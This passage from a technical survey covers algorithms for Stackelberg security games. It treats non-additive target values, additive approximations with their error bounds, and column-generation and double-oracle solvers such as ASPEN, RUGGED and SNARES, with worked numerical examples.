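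Ignoring the penalty adds a separate error. In the researchers' example with two sources and two targets, a penalty above 1.2 would let the defender deter the attacker completely, but he is not deterred in the simplified game. The researchers note that GRANDE's error in the original game could be unbounded.

In practice, GRANDE did better than these worst cases. On 50 random networks with two sources and two targets, its average error was under 10 percent of the targets' total worth when rates rose in steps of 1 percent, and under 5 percent with steps of 0.1 percent. With steps of 10 percent, some strategies were worthless. The true errors may be larger, because the comparison solutions came from a nonlinear solver that sometimes found only a local optimum. GRANDE's advantage is speed. It solved a network with 2,000 nodes, 200 sources and 20 targets in about 50 hours, while the exact method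 took over three minutes with only three sources and three targets.

### Targets that matter together

Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, show how dependence between targets can mislead a defender. They value a network by summing the squares of the sizes of its connected parts, which counts the pairs of nodes that can reach each other. Their example has 20 nodes and a value of 20² = 400 when intact. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone lowers the value by 39, and removing node 3 or node 4 alone lowers it by 75. But removing nodes 1 and 2 together lowers it by 238, because it splits the network into two parts of nine nodes each, while removing nodes 3 and 4 together lowers it by 142.

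Suppose the defender can protect either nodes 1 and 2 or nodes 3 and 4. If she adds up the separate losses, she values the first pair at 78 and the second at 150, and protects the first pair 34 percent of the time. With the true losses, she should protect it 63 percent of the time. If she uses the additive strategy, the attacker strikes nodes 1 and 2 and gets 157 on average, compared with 89 against the correct strategy.

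The exact theory replaces each payoff with what researchers call common utilities. The common utility of a set of targets is the part of its worth that its smaller subsets do not account for. For a pair, it is the worth of the pair minus the worths of its two members. Nodes 1 and 2 have a common utility of 238 − 39 − 39 = 160, and nodes 3 and 4 have one of 142 − 75 − 75 = −8. For larger sets,

```
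common utility of U  =  sum over subsets V of U of  (−1)^(|U| − |V|) · worth(V)
```

where |U| is the number of targets in U. Adding up the common utilities of all the subsets of U gives back its worth. If a guard stops an attack completely, the attacker's expected payoff is therefore

```
sum over sets U of  P(attacker strikes all of U) · P(defender leaves all of U open) · common utility of U
```

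This is the formula for an additive game with each set treated as a target. In an additive game, only single targets have a nonzero common utility, so the formula uses only each target's attack and coverage probabilities. In other games, the players need one probability for each set with a nonzero common utility. With 100 targets and at most two strikes, there are at most 5,050 such sets (100 single targets and 4,950 pairs). In *Non-additive Security Games*, Wang, Liu and Shroff (2017) prove that the number of sets also limits the rank of the payoff matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows.

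The game can be hard to solve even when it involves only a small number of probabilities, because the defender still needs a mixed strategy that produces them. Wang and Shroff prove that, when the number of strikes is a fixed constant, the zero-sum game can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best response can be computed in polynomial time, as in Xu's theorem for one strike. They prove the same for strong Stackelberg equilibria in general-sum games by solving one program for each possible attack.

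In the best-response problem, each target i has a variable x(i) that is 1 if the target is open and 0 if it has a guard. The defender minimizes a weighted sum of products of these variables, with one product for each set of targets. The weights depend on the common utilities and the attack probabilities. For additive payoffs, the sum has no products of two or more variables, and she guards the targets with the largest weights. Payoffs that depend on pairs of targets are enough to make the problem NP-hard in general. For example, if single targets are worth nothing, certain pairs are very valuable, and each guard has a cost, the defender wants the fewest guards that cover at least one member of every valuable pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

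Wang and colleagues identify the following cases. The second and third assume that the defender pays for each guard and can use as many as she likes.

| Common utilities | Difficulty | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero except for single targets | Polynomial | Pick the largest weights |
| Nonzero only within separate groups of at most about log n targets | Polynomial | Try every combination in each group |
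| Zero or negative except for single targets, with a fixed number of strikes | Polynomial | Submodular minimization |
| General, with two or more strikes | NP-hard | Approximation |

The third case covers targets whose losses overlap, like nodes 3 and 4. Tree networks lead to the same kind of best-response problem. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so any connection lost when two nodes go down is also lost when at least one of them goes down alone. In the 20-node network, removing both nodes 1 and 2 has such a large effect because each provides a way around the other.

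Wang and Shroff also claim to extend the equivalence to Nash equilibria of additive general-sum games with several strikes. That would answer the question Korzhyk left open about guards who differ or follow schedules. Their proof rescales the attack probabilities to make the game zero-sum, but the rescaling also changes which targets the attacker prefers. For example, suppose there is one guard, one strike and two targets, each worth 1 to the attacker if open and 0 if guarded. Suppose also that guarding target 1 saves the defender ten times as much as guarding target 2. In equilibrium, the guard covers each target with probability 1/2. The rescaled game instead gives probabilities of 10/11 for target 1 and 1/11 for target 2, so the attacker would always strike target 2.

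### The nearest additive game

Clanin and Bhattacharya avoid the hard cases by solving the nearest additive game. For each payoff function, they choose one number per target and approximate the worth of a set of targets by the sum of its numbers. They choose the numbers to minimize the squared differences between these sums and the true worths, added up over all sets the attacker could strike. This is an ordinary least squares problem, so it always has exactly one solution. Their printed formula for the solution has a sign error, but the linear equations it comes from are correct and easy to solve.

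Clanin and Bhattacharya tested additive approximations on a standard 14-node model of a power grid, where the attacker cuts two lines and the defender protects two. The true value of the game is about 15.1. The nearest additive game has a value of 17.8, which is 17.8 percent too high. Adding up the damage from single-line failures gives 20.6, which is 36.3 percent too high. These percentages compare the values of different games and don't measure how much the defender would lose by using the approximate strategy in the original game. Clanin and Bhattacharya leave open when that loss can be bounded.

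Least squares counts every set equally, so a single very important pair has little influence on the fit when there are many other sets. Suppose there are 100 targets worth 1 each, except that targets 1 and 2 are worth 20 together if the attacker destroys both. The attacker has two strikes and the defender has one guard. The best additive fit values targets 1 and 2 at 1.18 each and the others at 0.998. Its root-mean-square error over the 5,050 possible attacks is only 0.25, but it undervalues the critical pair by 17.6.

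The resulting strategy puts the guard at target 1 or 2 only 32 percent of the time. The attacker strikes both and gets 13.9 on average. If the guard always stayed at target 1, the attacker could get no more than 2. Adding more ordinary targets reduces the average error further but increases the defender's loss.

### A bound that depends on the largest error

The size of the largest error in the matrix does limit the damage in a zero-sum game. Let M be the true payoff matrix, with value v, and let M′ be an approximation with value v′, such that no entry differs from the true one by more than e. An expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so for any pair of mixed strategies the two matrices give expected payoffs that differ by at most e. Two conclusions follow:

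1. If the defender plays her true optimal strategy in the approximate game, the attacker gets at most v + e, so v′ ≤ v + e. The same argument with the matrices exchanged gives v ≤ v′ + e. The values therefore differ by at most e.
2. If she plays the approximate game's optimal strategy in the real game, the attacker gets at most v′ + e, which is at most v + 2e. The strategy's exploitability is therefore at most 2e.

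The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose the attacker has one option and the defender has two, with true losses to her of 0 and 2e. An approximation that lists both losses as e is off by only e, but a defender who relies on it may choose the option that loses 2e.

In the 20-node network, ignoring the common utility of −8 gives e = 8, so the exploitability is at most 16. The defender then protects nodes 1 and 2 about 61 percent of the time instead of 63 percent, and her actual extra loss is 3.1. Ignoring the 160 as well gives e = 160 and an actual extra loss of 68. RANGER's matrix is off by H wherever an attacker heading for target 2 would meet two checkpoints, so the bound grows with H, and so does the real error.

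Wang and colleagues use a bound of this kind to simplify large games by setting every common utility below some threshold to zero, which often splits the targets into small separate groups. If the attacker strikes at most c targets, each payoff is a sum of at most 2^c common utilities, so each entry changes by at most 2^c times the threshold, and the exploitability is at most twice that amount. In simulations on several kinds of network, including a 39-node Italian communication network, allowing a 10 percent error made the groups small enough for a polynomial-time solution.

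The bound also suggests that the additive approximation with the smallest worst error is better than the least-squares one. Finding it takes a linear program with one unknown per target, one more for the error, and two constraints per possible attack. In the game with 100 targets, this approximation assigns a value of 7 to each of targets 1 and 2 and a value of 1 to each of the others, with a worst error of 6. The guard then always stands at target 1 or target 2, and the attacker gets at most 2, which is within 0.02 of the optimum.

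No such bound holds for general-sum games, because a tiny error in the attacker's payoffs can change which action he chooses. In the two-by-two game from Paruchuri and colleagues, the defender's best commitment leaves the attacker indifferent between an action that gives her 3.67 and one that gives her 1.67. If his payoffs differ even slightly from her estimates, she may get 1.67.

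## Adding defender schedules one at a time

When coverage probabilities are not enough, the defender has to choose among whole allocations, of which there may be more than 10²⁰. Column generation solves the defender's linear program while generating only a few hundred of them. It suits games in which the defender has too many pure strategies to list but the attacker has only a few. When both players have too many, the algorithm has to generate strategies for both.

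### Why a few columns are enough

The defender never needs more joint schedules than there are targets, and counting constraints shows why. The zero-sum program from the first section, with n targets and N defender columns, has N + 1 unknowns, the N probabilities and the value v. A linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns.

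Besides the constraints x(j) ≥ 0, there are only n + 1 others: one for each target, and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At least N − n of the constraints x(j) ≥ 0 must therefore hold with equality, so at least N − n columns have probability zero. With 200 flights, ten marshals and 1,000 possible tours, there are up to 2.6 × 10²³ joint schedules, and the defender needs at most 200 of them.

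Nobody knows in advance which 200 columns the solution needs, so column generation starts with a few, solves the restricted game they form, and searches for a missing column that would improve the answer. If it finds one, it adds it and solves again. This search is called the pricing problem, and Barnhart, Johnson and colleagues (1994), in *Branch-and-Price*, describe it as a test of optimality. If the search finds no such column, the solution of the restricted game also solves the full game.

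### A complete run

The search uses dual prices, which a linear-program solver returns with the solution. The dual price of a constraint is how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were relaxed by one unit. In a zero-sum game, the dual prices of the target constraints are the attacker's optimal attack probabilities in the restricted game. The best column to add is therefore the defender's best response to those probabilities.

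The game with targets A, B, C and D, worth 2, 3, 4 and 6, shows how this works. There are two guards and one strike, and the value is known to be 1.6. The run below starts with the pair C, D and breaks ties in favor of the more valuable targets:

| Round | Pair added | Attacker's optimal mix | Attacker's payoff | Best response | Payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | B always | 3 | B, D | 0 |
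| 2 | B, D | A always | 2 | A, D | 0 |
| 3 | A, D | A 6/13, B 4/13, C 3/13 | 1.846 | B, C | 0.923 |
| 4 | B, C | A 0.4, B 0.267, C 0.2, D 0.133 | 1.6 | no improvement | 1.6 |

In round 3, a guard at A, B or C saves the defender 12/13, which is the target's worth times its attack probability. A guard at D saves nothing, because the attacker never goes there when every pair found so far includes D. Guarding B and C is therefore a best response.

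With the attack mix in round 4, a guard at any target reduces the attacker's expected payoff by 0.8. He would get 3.2 with no guards, and a pair can reduce that by at most 1.6, so he gets at least 1.6 against every pair, including those the method never generated. The defender's mix holds him to 1.6, so both mixes are optimal. The defender's mix is the four-pair strategy from the first section, and the pairs A, B and A, C never entered the program.

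### Prices in a general-sum game

ASPEN (Accelerated SPARS Engine, where SPARS stands for "security problems with arbitrary schedules") applies column generation to general-sum games. Like Conitzer and Sandholm's method, it uses one linear program per attacked target. For a given target t*, the program over the known joint schedules is:

```
maximize    D(t*)
subject to  A(t)  ≤  A(t*)                 for every other target t
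            sum over j of x(j)  =  1,      x(j) ≥ 0
where       c(t)  =  sum of x(j) over the known joint schedules j that cover t
```

Let r(t) be the dual price of the constraint for target t, R the sum of these prices, and h the dual price of the constraint on total probability. A guard then has the following worth to the defender:

```
at the attacked target:   Dp(t*) − Du(t*)  −  R · (Au(t*) − Ap(t*))
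at any other target:      r(t) · (Au(t) − Ap(t))
```

A guard at t* reduces the damage from an attack there but also makes t* less attractive, so the attacker might choose another target. A guard at another target helps by keeping the attacker from preferring that target. The gain from adding a joint schedule is the total value of its guards at the targets it covers, minus h. Jain and colleagues call the negative of this gain the reduced cost.

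In the two-target game from the section on coverage probabilities, the attacker gets −10 for striking a guarded target, 30 for striking target 1 unguarded, and 10 for striking target 2 unguarded. When he strikes target 2, the defender gets 2 if it is guarded and −4 if not. Suppose t* is target 2 and the only known column puts the single guard at target 1. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −4. The constraint has slack because the attacker gets 10 from target 2 and would get −10 from target 1. So r(1) and h are both zero, and a guard at target 2 is worth 2 − (−4) = 6.

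Adding that column gives coverage of 2/3 at target 1 and 1/3 at target 2, and a defender payoff of −2. The dual value r(1) is now 0.1. A guard at target 1 is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, a guard at target 2 is worth 6 − 0.1 × 20 = 4, and h is also 4. Neither column has a positive gain, so the method stops.

If the program instead starts with only the column that guards target 2, the attacker strictly prefers target 1, so the program for target 2 has no solution, even though it has one with both columns. In such cases, Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, use Farkas pricing, which looks for columns that make the program solvable. This slowed their solver, so they started with more columns instead in most of their tests.

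### Finding the best joint schedule

ASPEN cannot calculate the gain of 10²³ joint schedules one by one, so Jain and colleagues treat the search as a network flow problem. A source node supplies one unit of flow for each marshal, and each tour is a separate path from the source to a sink. Each flight on a tour is a link in its path, and flow over that link adds the value of guarding the flight. An extra path with no value carries the marshals who are not assigned a tour. The flow with the highest total value gives the best joint schedule. A problem with 1,000 tours of five flights needs only 5,000 flight links.

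A flight that belongs to several tours appears on several paths, so the program also requires that the total flow over all of that flight's links is at most 1. Suppose a marshal is worth 3, 5, 4 and 3 on flights 1 to 4, and the tours are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The best single tour is {2, 3}, worth 9, but it overlaps both of the others, so it leaves no tour for a second marshal. Two marshals do best with {1, 2} and {3, 4}, worth 15 together.

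This extra requirement makes the problem harder than an ordinary network flow problem. Ordinary flow problems with whole-number capacities always have an optimal solution in whole numbers, which is why fast algorithms exist for them. With the requirement, the best flow may send half a marshal on each of three overlapping tours, so the solver must search for whole-number solutions, which can take exponential time.

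### Choosing which targets to try

With 200 flights, ASPEN might have to run column generation 200 times, once for each flight that could be attacked. A branch-and-bound search avoids most of these runs. It computes an upper bound on the defender's payoff for an attack on each flight and tries the flight with the highest bound first. It stops when the best payoff found is at least as high as every remaining bound.

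The usual bound comes from letting the attacker's choice variables take fractional values. This works badly here because a large constant, Z, switches off the constraints for targets the attacker does not strike. If the choice variable for each of 200 targets is 1/200, every target's constraints are loosened by 99.5 percent of Z and restrict almost nothing.

Jain and colleagues replaced this bound with ORIGAMI-S, a version of ORIGAMI that accounts for schedules in a simplified way. It minimizes the attacker's best payoff, but the coverage it assigns may not be achievable with any combination of tours. It limits total coverage to the number of marshals times the length of the longest tour, which is 50 flights for ten marshals on tours of up to five. It also uses one flight to represent each tour and requires that the coverage the tours give to these flights not exceed the number of marshals.

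Let k be the attacker's payoff in the ORIGAMI-S solution. Every real defender strategy also satisfies the two limits, so the attacker gets at least k against it. If he strikes target t, then the coverage of t and the defender's payoff there can be no higher than in the ORIGAMI-S solution. If he would get less than k at t even with no guard there, he will never strike it, and ASPEN can skip it.

The two-target game has no tours to simplify, so the bounds of −3.33 for target 1 and −2 for target 2 are exact. ASPEN solves the program for target 2, gets −2, and stops without generating any columns for target 1.

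### How many columns ASPEN needs

Jain and colleagues first compared ASPEN with ERASER-C on random air marshal problems with round trips of two flights, where ERASER-C's coverage is correct. They averaged run times over 15 games and stopped any run after 30 minutes. ERASER-C produces only coverage probabilities, so they added the time column generation took to turn these into joint schedules. ASPEN was the fastest method, and in some games it was six times faster than ERASER-C.

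The number of columns each method generated explains much of this. With 200 targets, 600 schedules and 10 to 50 marshals, ASPEN generated 126 to 327 columns on average, and the conversion for ERASER-C generated 204 to 508. Branch and price with the usual bounds generated 1,393 to 1,976 within the time limit.

ERASER-C cannot handle longer tours correctly, and no other correct method could solve games of this size, so the second set of tests covers ASPEN alone. These games had 200 targets and 1,000 schedules. The table shows the average number of columns over 10 games:

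| Marshals | 3 targets per schedule | 4 targets per schedule | 5 targets per schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 456 | 518 | 658 |
| 10 | 510 | 733 | 941 |
| 15 | 649 | 920 | 1,092 |
| 20 | 937 | 1,114 | 1,124 |

Ten marshals can combine the 1,000 schedules in 2.6 × 10²³ ways, and 20 marshals in 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways, though overlapping tours rule some of these out. ASPEN generated about 400 to 1,200 columns, and a solution needs at most 200.

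Run time rises with the number of columns. It increased as schedules covered more targets. With five targets per schedule, however, going from 10 to 20 marshals changed run time little and raised the number of columns only from 941 to 1,124.

The general approach did less well in other tests. Lagos, Ordóñez and Labbé (2017), in *A Branch and Price Algorithm for a Stackelberg Security Game*, ran four methods on 500 random games with 50 to 100 targets and a two-hour limit. No method solved every game, and the most successful, which used ASPEN's formulation, solved 94.2 percent. The study used standard branching instead of ORIGAMI-S and drew payoffs from a highly skewed distribution, either of which might explain why these smaller games were so difficult.

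An alternative to ASPEN's formulation has no large constant and needs no branching when there is a single type of attacker, while ASPEN needed 138 branching nodes on average. The alternative was nearly five times faster than ASPEN in games with many resources. But its linear programs take longer to solve because they have a variable for each combination of a joint schedule and a target, and it finished only 87.6 percent of the games.

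### What an unfinished run guarantees

Column generation often improves quickly at first and then spends many rounds on tiny gains, which Barnhart and colleagues call tailing off. An agency may prefer to stop early, and the dual prices tell it how much it could lose. If no joint schedule has a gain above g, then

```
best possible payoff  ≤  current payoff  +  g
```

The defender's probabilities add up to 1, so she cannot improve by more than g, the largest gain available from any single column. Lübbecke's *Column Generation* (2010) gives the general bound, which is g times an upper limit on the sum of the variables. That limit is 1 here.

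In round 3 of the run above, the defender's strategy limits the attacker's payoff to 1.846, and the defender's best response to the attacker's current mix limits it to 0.923. The value of the game must lie between the two, so if the method stops there, the defender's strategy has an exploitability of at most 1.846 − 0.923 = 0.923. The value of the game is 1.6, so the true exploitability is 1.846 − 1.6 = 0.246. The bound becomes exact when the method finishes, but it can get worse from one round to the next, so a program should keep the best bound found so far.

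In a general-sum game, this bound applies only to the current attacked target, so the defender also needs the ORIGAMI-S bounds for the others. In the two-target game, after the first round for target 2, the defender's payoff is −4 and the largest gain is 6, so the dual prices give an upper bound of 2. ORIGAMI-S gives upper bounds of −2 for target 2 and −3.33 for target 1. Stopping then would therefore lose the defender at most 2, and in this game the loss is exactly 2.

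The bound is valid only if the pricing problem is solved exactly or the program has an upper limit on the largest gain. A heuristic that finds no good column does not prove that none exists. Barnhart and colleagues describe an airline crew scheduling problem with 400 flights in which the linear program, after 9,400 generated columns, gave an apparent lower bound of about 1,600 on the cost of any schedule. The bound was wrong because the approximate pricing had missed useful columns, and the researchers later found a schedule that cost 800.

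### When pricing is hard

In a zero-sum game, pricing, the step that finds the next defender strategy to add, is the defender's best-response problem. It is therefore NP-hard wherever that problem is, including in games with schedules of three or more targets and in the information-leakage games of Xu and colleagues. Column generation reduces the memory needed to compute the defender's strategy, but each round may still require solving a hard integer program.

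A common compromise is to use a fast heuristic until it finds no column with a positive gain, then switch to an exact solver. Any improving column is useful, so only the last step has to be exact. The heuristic makes rounds faster, but more of them may be needed. In Lagos and colleagues' tests, a greedy heuristic of this kind slightly lowered the share of games solved.

Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues used this approach for a defender with a fixed budget and targets that cost different amounts to protect. In this setting, coverage probabilities that meet the budget on average may be impossible to achieve. If two targets cost 6 each and the budget is 10, the average cost allows coverage of 5/6 at both, but the defender can protect only one target at a time, so equal coverage cannot exceed 1/2. Pricing is a knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of targets within the budget.

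The new program also replaces the constant Z with separate constants for each target the attacker might strike, each only as large as that attack requires. On games with 20 to 40 targets and up to six types of attacker, it solved 98 percent within an hour, compared with about 90 percent for the old program. It generated about half as many columns and took 19 percent as long on the games that finished. Adding one column per round worked better than adding five or ten, and smoothing the dual prices between rounds made little difference. *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* (2025), the published version, also reports lower memory use.

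If the coverage probabilities are known to be implementable, the defender can avoid this difficulty by solving for coverage first and using column generation only to convert the result into a mixed strategy. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* describes such a method, in which the conversion takes polynomial time.

### Coordinated patrols and other extensions

ASPEN's pricing adds up a separate value for each covered target, which is wrong if patrols are more effective together. Suppose one patrol at a train station is 40 percent effective and two that arrive together are 90 percent effective. If full protection of the station is worth 10, one patrol is worth 4, and a second arriving with it adds 5.

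*Efficiently Solving Joint Activity Based Security Games* (Shieh, Jain and colleagues, 2013) presents two branch-and-price algorithms for such games, the exact SMARTO and the heuristic SMARTH. They generate patrols for one unit at a time and adjust the rewards after each, so that the second patrol's plan includes the extra 5. To keep the network of possible patrols small, they order locations by solving a traveling salesman problem. Their upper bounds, like those of ORIGAMI-S, come from a game with only the most important scheduling constraints.

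Planning one unit at a time can miss the best combination. Suppose full protection of a second station is worth 11, but only the first unit can reach it. That unit is planned before the other, so it goes to the second station and earns 4.4. The other unit then earns 4 at the first station, for a total of 8.4. The two units would have earned 9 together at the first station.

*Security Games with Protection Externalities* proves that finding the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard when a guard also protects neighboring targets. It offers a column-generation method, CLASPE, which speeds up pricing with a greedy algorithm. The algorithm always finds a column within a constant factor of the best, and this kind of guarantee can also provide a bound for an unfinished run. If greedy pricing always achieves at least half the best total worth, for example, then twice the greedy total minus h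 is an upper limit on the gain.

Recent work uses the same procedure with different pricing problems. *GUARD* (2025), a collection of realistic games for testing algorithms, writes the defender's best response as an integer program. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each schedule of each resource and another for each target, indicating whether it is covered. In *The Price of Covertness* (2026), the defender chooses among finitely many sensor allocations to detect a vehicle, which has infinitely many possible routes through an uncertain flow. The method therefore adds routes instead of defender schedules, one per round, and finds the best route by solving a differential equation. Each round still gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, provided that the solver finds the best route exactly.

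## Growing both sides of the matrix

Column generation keeps the defender's list of strategies short, but its linear program still has a constraint for every attacker strategy. When the attacker chooses a route through a city, there are too many routes to list. The double oracle method starts with a few strategies for each player and adds to both lists.

### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised the method for a robot that has to cross a building past hidden sensors. It needs two oracles, one that finds the defender's best response to any attacker mix and one that does the same for the attacker. Each round has three steps:

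1. Solve the restricted game formed by the strategies found so far. This gives an optimal mix for each player within that game.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mix, searching all pure strategies and not just the known ones.
3. Add any new best responses to the restricted game. If neither is new, stop.

The best responses also bound the value of the full game to the attacker. Let L be the attacker's payoff when the defender plays her best response to his current mix. He can guarantee himself L by playing that mix, so the value is at least L. Let U be his payoff when he plays his best response to the defender's current mix. She can hold him to U by playing that mix, so the value is at most U.

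This gives a short proof that the method is correct. Suppose a round adds no strategies. Then the defender's best response was already in the restricted game. No defender strategy in that game can hold the attacker's mix below the game's value, so L equals that value. By the same argument, U does too. The value of the full game lies between L and U, so it also equals the restricted value, and both mixes are optimal in the full game. The method must reach such a round because every earlier round adds at least one strategy and there are finitely many.

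### A run on the four-target game

The 6 by 6 game from the first section has four targets worth 2, 3, 4 and 6, with two guards and two strikes. Its value is 3.2. In the run below, both players start with the pair C and D. "Known" means the best response was already in the restricted game.

| Round | Restricted game's value | Defender's best response | Lower limit L | Attacker's best response | Upper limit U |
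|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | known | 0 | A, B | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | A, B | 0 | known | 5 |
| 3 | 3.333 | B, D | 2.667 | B, D | 4 |
| 4 | 2.857 | known | 2.857 | A, C | 4.857 |
| 5 | 3.214 | B, C | 3 | B, C | 3.429 |
| 6 | 3.143 | known | 3.143 | A, D | 4 |
| 7 | 3.2 | known | 3.2 | known | 3.2 |

In round 3, the matrix contains two pairs for each player, A and B or C and D. The defender guards C and D two thirds of the time, and the attacker strikes A and B two thirds of the time. Against the attacker's mix, a guard saves 2 on average at B or D and 1.333 at A or C. A strike earns the same amounts against the defender's mix, so each player's best response is the pair B and D.

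The restricted value moves above and below the game's value of 3.2, so it is not a limit on that value. It was a limit in column generation because the attacker already had all his strategies. The upper limit can also get worse, as it does in rounds 4 and 6. A defender who has to stop after round 6 should therefore use her mix from round 5, which holds the attacker to 3.429. Since the game's value is at least 3.143, that mix has an exploitability of at most 0.286. Its actual exploitability is 0.229, compared with 0.8 for the mix from round 6.

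The method saves little on so small a matrix, ending with all six attacker pairs and four of the six defender pairs. It saved a great deal in the robot problem, where McMahan and colleagues divided a map of a university hall into a grid and let the opponent choose among 16 to 328 sensor placements. The method finished in 14 to 47 rounds. With 92 placements on a grid of 135 by 113 cells, it took 18.3 seconds, compared with 8,713 seconds for the full linear program, though a shortage of memory slowed the full program.

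### RUGGED and the streets of Mumbai

RUGGED (Randomization in Urban Graphs by Generating strategies for Enemy and Defender) applies the method to the checkpoint game from the first section. Jain and colleagues wrote it to replace RANGER, whose added-up coverage probabilities can be badly wrong. If T(j) is the worth of the target at the end of route j, the linear program for the restricted game is:

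```
minimize    v
subject to  T(j) · (sum of x(i) over the known allocations i that miss route j)  ≤  v

for every known route j
            sum over i of x(i)  =  1,     x(i) ≥ 0
```

The linear program works with whole allocations, so a route that passes through two checkpoints on the same day counts as blocked once. As in column generation, the dual values give the attacker's mixed strategy, written here as a(j).

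To find the defender's best response, RUGGED solves an integer program. Let p(e) be 1 if there is a checkpoint on street e, and z(j) be 1 if the checkpoints stop route j:

```
maximize    sum over known routes j of  a(j) · T(j) · z(j)
subject to  z(j)  ≤  sum of p(e) over the streets e on route j,     0 ≤ z(j) ≤ 1
            sum over e of p(e)  ≤  m,     p(e) is 0 or 1
```

The defender's program considers every possible allocation but only the known routes, because the attacker's current mix uses no others. The attacker's oracle considers every possible route but only the known allocations. For each target, a second integer program builds a route street by street and adds up the probabilities of the known allocations that miss it. The oracle then picks the best route over all targets.

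The researchers ran RUGGED on maps of southern Mumbai, with two to four entry points along the coast and two to four targets. The table gives the running time in seconds:

| Checkpoints | Map with 45 intersections | Map with 129 intersections | Map with 252 intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 17 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 33 | 626 |
| 3 | 23 | 486 | 2,014 |
| 4 | 33 | 3,140 | 34,345 |

The largest map has about 600 streets. There are about 5 billion ways to place four checkpoints on them and at least 10¹² routes, so the full matrix would have more than 10²¹ entries. RUGGED solved the game exactly in nine and a half hours on a desktop computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. But adding the fourth checkpoint multiplied the running time by 17, and the researchers concluded that RUGGED needed more work before a city could use it.

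The oracles took far longer than the linear program in every round. Stopping early saves some of this time. On an artificial network with 50 nodes and two checkpoints, the limits came within 1 percent of the largest target's worth after about 210 rounds, while the exact solution took 310.

### Why both best responses are hard

Jain and colleagues proved the defender's problem NP-hard by reducing the set cover problem to it. Set cover asks whether some k of a given list of sets together contain every item. Their network has a start, a middle junction and one target. Each item has its own road from the start to the junction and another from the junction to the target. Each set with more than one item is a loop road that leaves the junction and returns to it. The attacker has one route per item, which runs through the loops of all the sets that contain that item.

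With items 1, 2 and 3 and sets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, route 1 passes both loops because item 1 is in both sets, and routes 2 and 3 pass one loop each. One checkpoint on each loop stops all three routes, just as the two sets together contain all three items. A checkpoint on an item's own road acts like a set containing only that item. So k checkpoints can stop every route exactly when k sets cover every item.

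Fast algorithms for finding the safest path can fail on the attacker's problem, because they assume that the safest way to a junction is also the best start to any longer trip through it. Suppose the attacker can reach a junction by road 1 or road 2 and must then take road 3. On half of all days the police have checkpoints on roads 1 and 3, on 40 percent they have one on road 2, and on the rest they have none. Road 2 is the safer way to the junction, with a 40 percent risk of being caught compared with 50 percent on road 1. But the police catch an attacker who takes roads 2 and 3 on 90 percent of days, and one who takes roads 1 and 3 on only 50 percent, because the checkpoints on roads 1 and 3 are in place on the same days.

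The hardness proof uses this effect to encode logical formulas. The attacker travels along a chain of junctions. For each clause of the formula, he chooses one of three parallel roads, each labeled with one of the clause's terms. For each of the n variables, he chooses a "true" or a "false" road. The police have 2n equally likely allocations, and each blocks all the roads with one label. Any route uses at least one label for every variable, so the police catch him at least half the time. They catch him exactly half the time only if he never uses both labels of a variable, in which case his labels make every clause true. Finding his best route would therefore show whether the formula can be true.

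A different payoff can make one side's best response easy to compute. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) studies a vehicle that pays a penalty for each disrupted road but keeps driving. The expected cost of a road is then its travel time plus its penalty times the probability of disruption, regardless of the rest of the route, so the driver's best response is an ordinary shortest path. The opponent has a budget to spend on disrupting roads, so its best response is still a knapsack problem, but existing software solves those quickly. The double oracle method solved games of realistic size in seconds to a few minutes.

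### SNARES: better starts and cheaper rounds

In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) sped up RUGGED by changing its starting strategies and oracles. They called the result SNARES (Securing Networks by Applying a Randomized Emplacement Strategy).

SNARES takes its starting strategies from a simpler game with only the most valuable target. The defender's best strategy in that game is to spread her checkpoints evenly over a minimum cut, the smallest set of streets that separates the target from all the entry points. SNARES samples allocations from this cut and, for each one, adds a short route that avoids it.

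The method's final answer is correct for any choice of starting strategies, because the proof of correctness does not depend on them, but the choice affects its running time. On random networks with 50 nodes, five targets and three checkpoints, RUGGED took 330 seconds on average. Starting from the minimum cut reduced this to 77 seconds, while starting from random allocations raised it to 435.

The oracles in SNARES first try a fast heuristic. The defender's heuristic places checkpoints one at a time, each on the street where it stops the most valuable remaining traffic. Suppose the attacker uses four routes to one target with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Street A carries routes 1 and 2, street B carries routes 3 and 4, and street C carries routes 2 and 3. The heuristic puts the first checkpoint on C and the second on either A or B, which stops the attacker 80 percent of the time,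 while checkpoints on A and B would stop him every time.

SNARES uses a heuristic strategy only if it improves on the restricted game's payoff by more than 0.001. Otherwise it runs the exact oracle. It stops only when neither exact oracle can gain more than 0.001, so the solution is exact to within that tolerance. If SNARES used only the heuristic for the defender, it could stop too soon. Jain and colleagues prove that the defender would then do at least as well as if she played optimally about 63 percent of the time and had no checkpoints the rest of the time. This guarantee is weak when an undefended attack does great damage. If the optimum is a loss of 100 and the most valuable target is worth 1,000, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 431.

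The defender's exact oracle ran in only 1.7 percent of rounds, and the attacker's in 15.8 percent. On the same 50-node networks, the heuristics alone cut the time from 330 seconds to 4.5 seconds. On the map with 252 intersections and four checkpoints, SNARES took 31 seconds instead of nine and a half hours, though it ran on a newer computer with eight times the memory.

SNARES also solved games on the full road network of Mumbai, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. The times below are in seconds, averaged over 30 games with three entry points:

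| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 5 | 1,209 | 7,289 |
| 10 | 27 | 130 |
| 15 | 13 | 101 |

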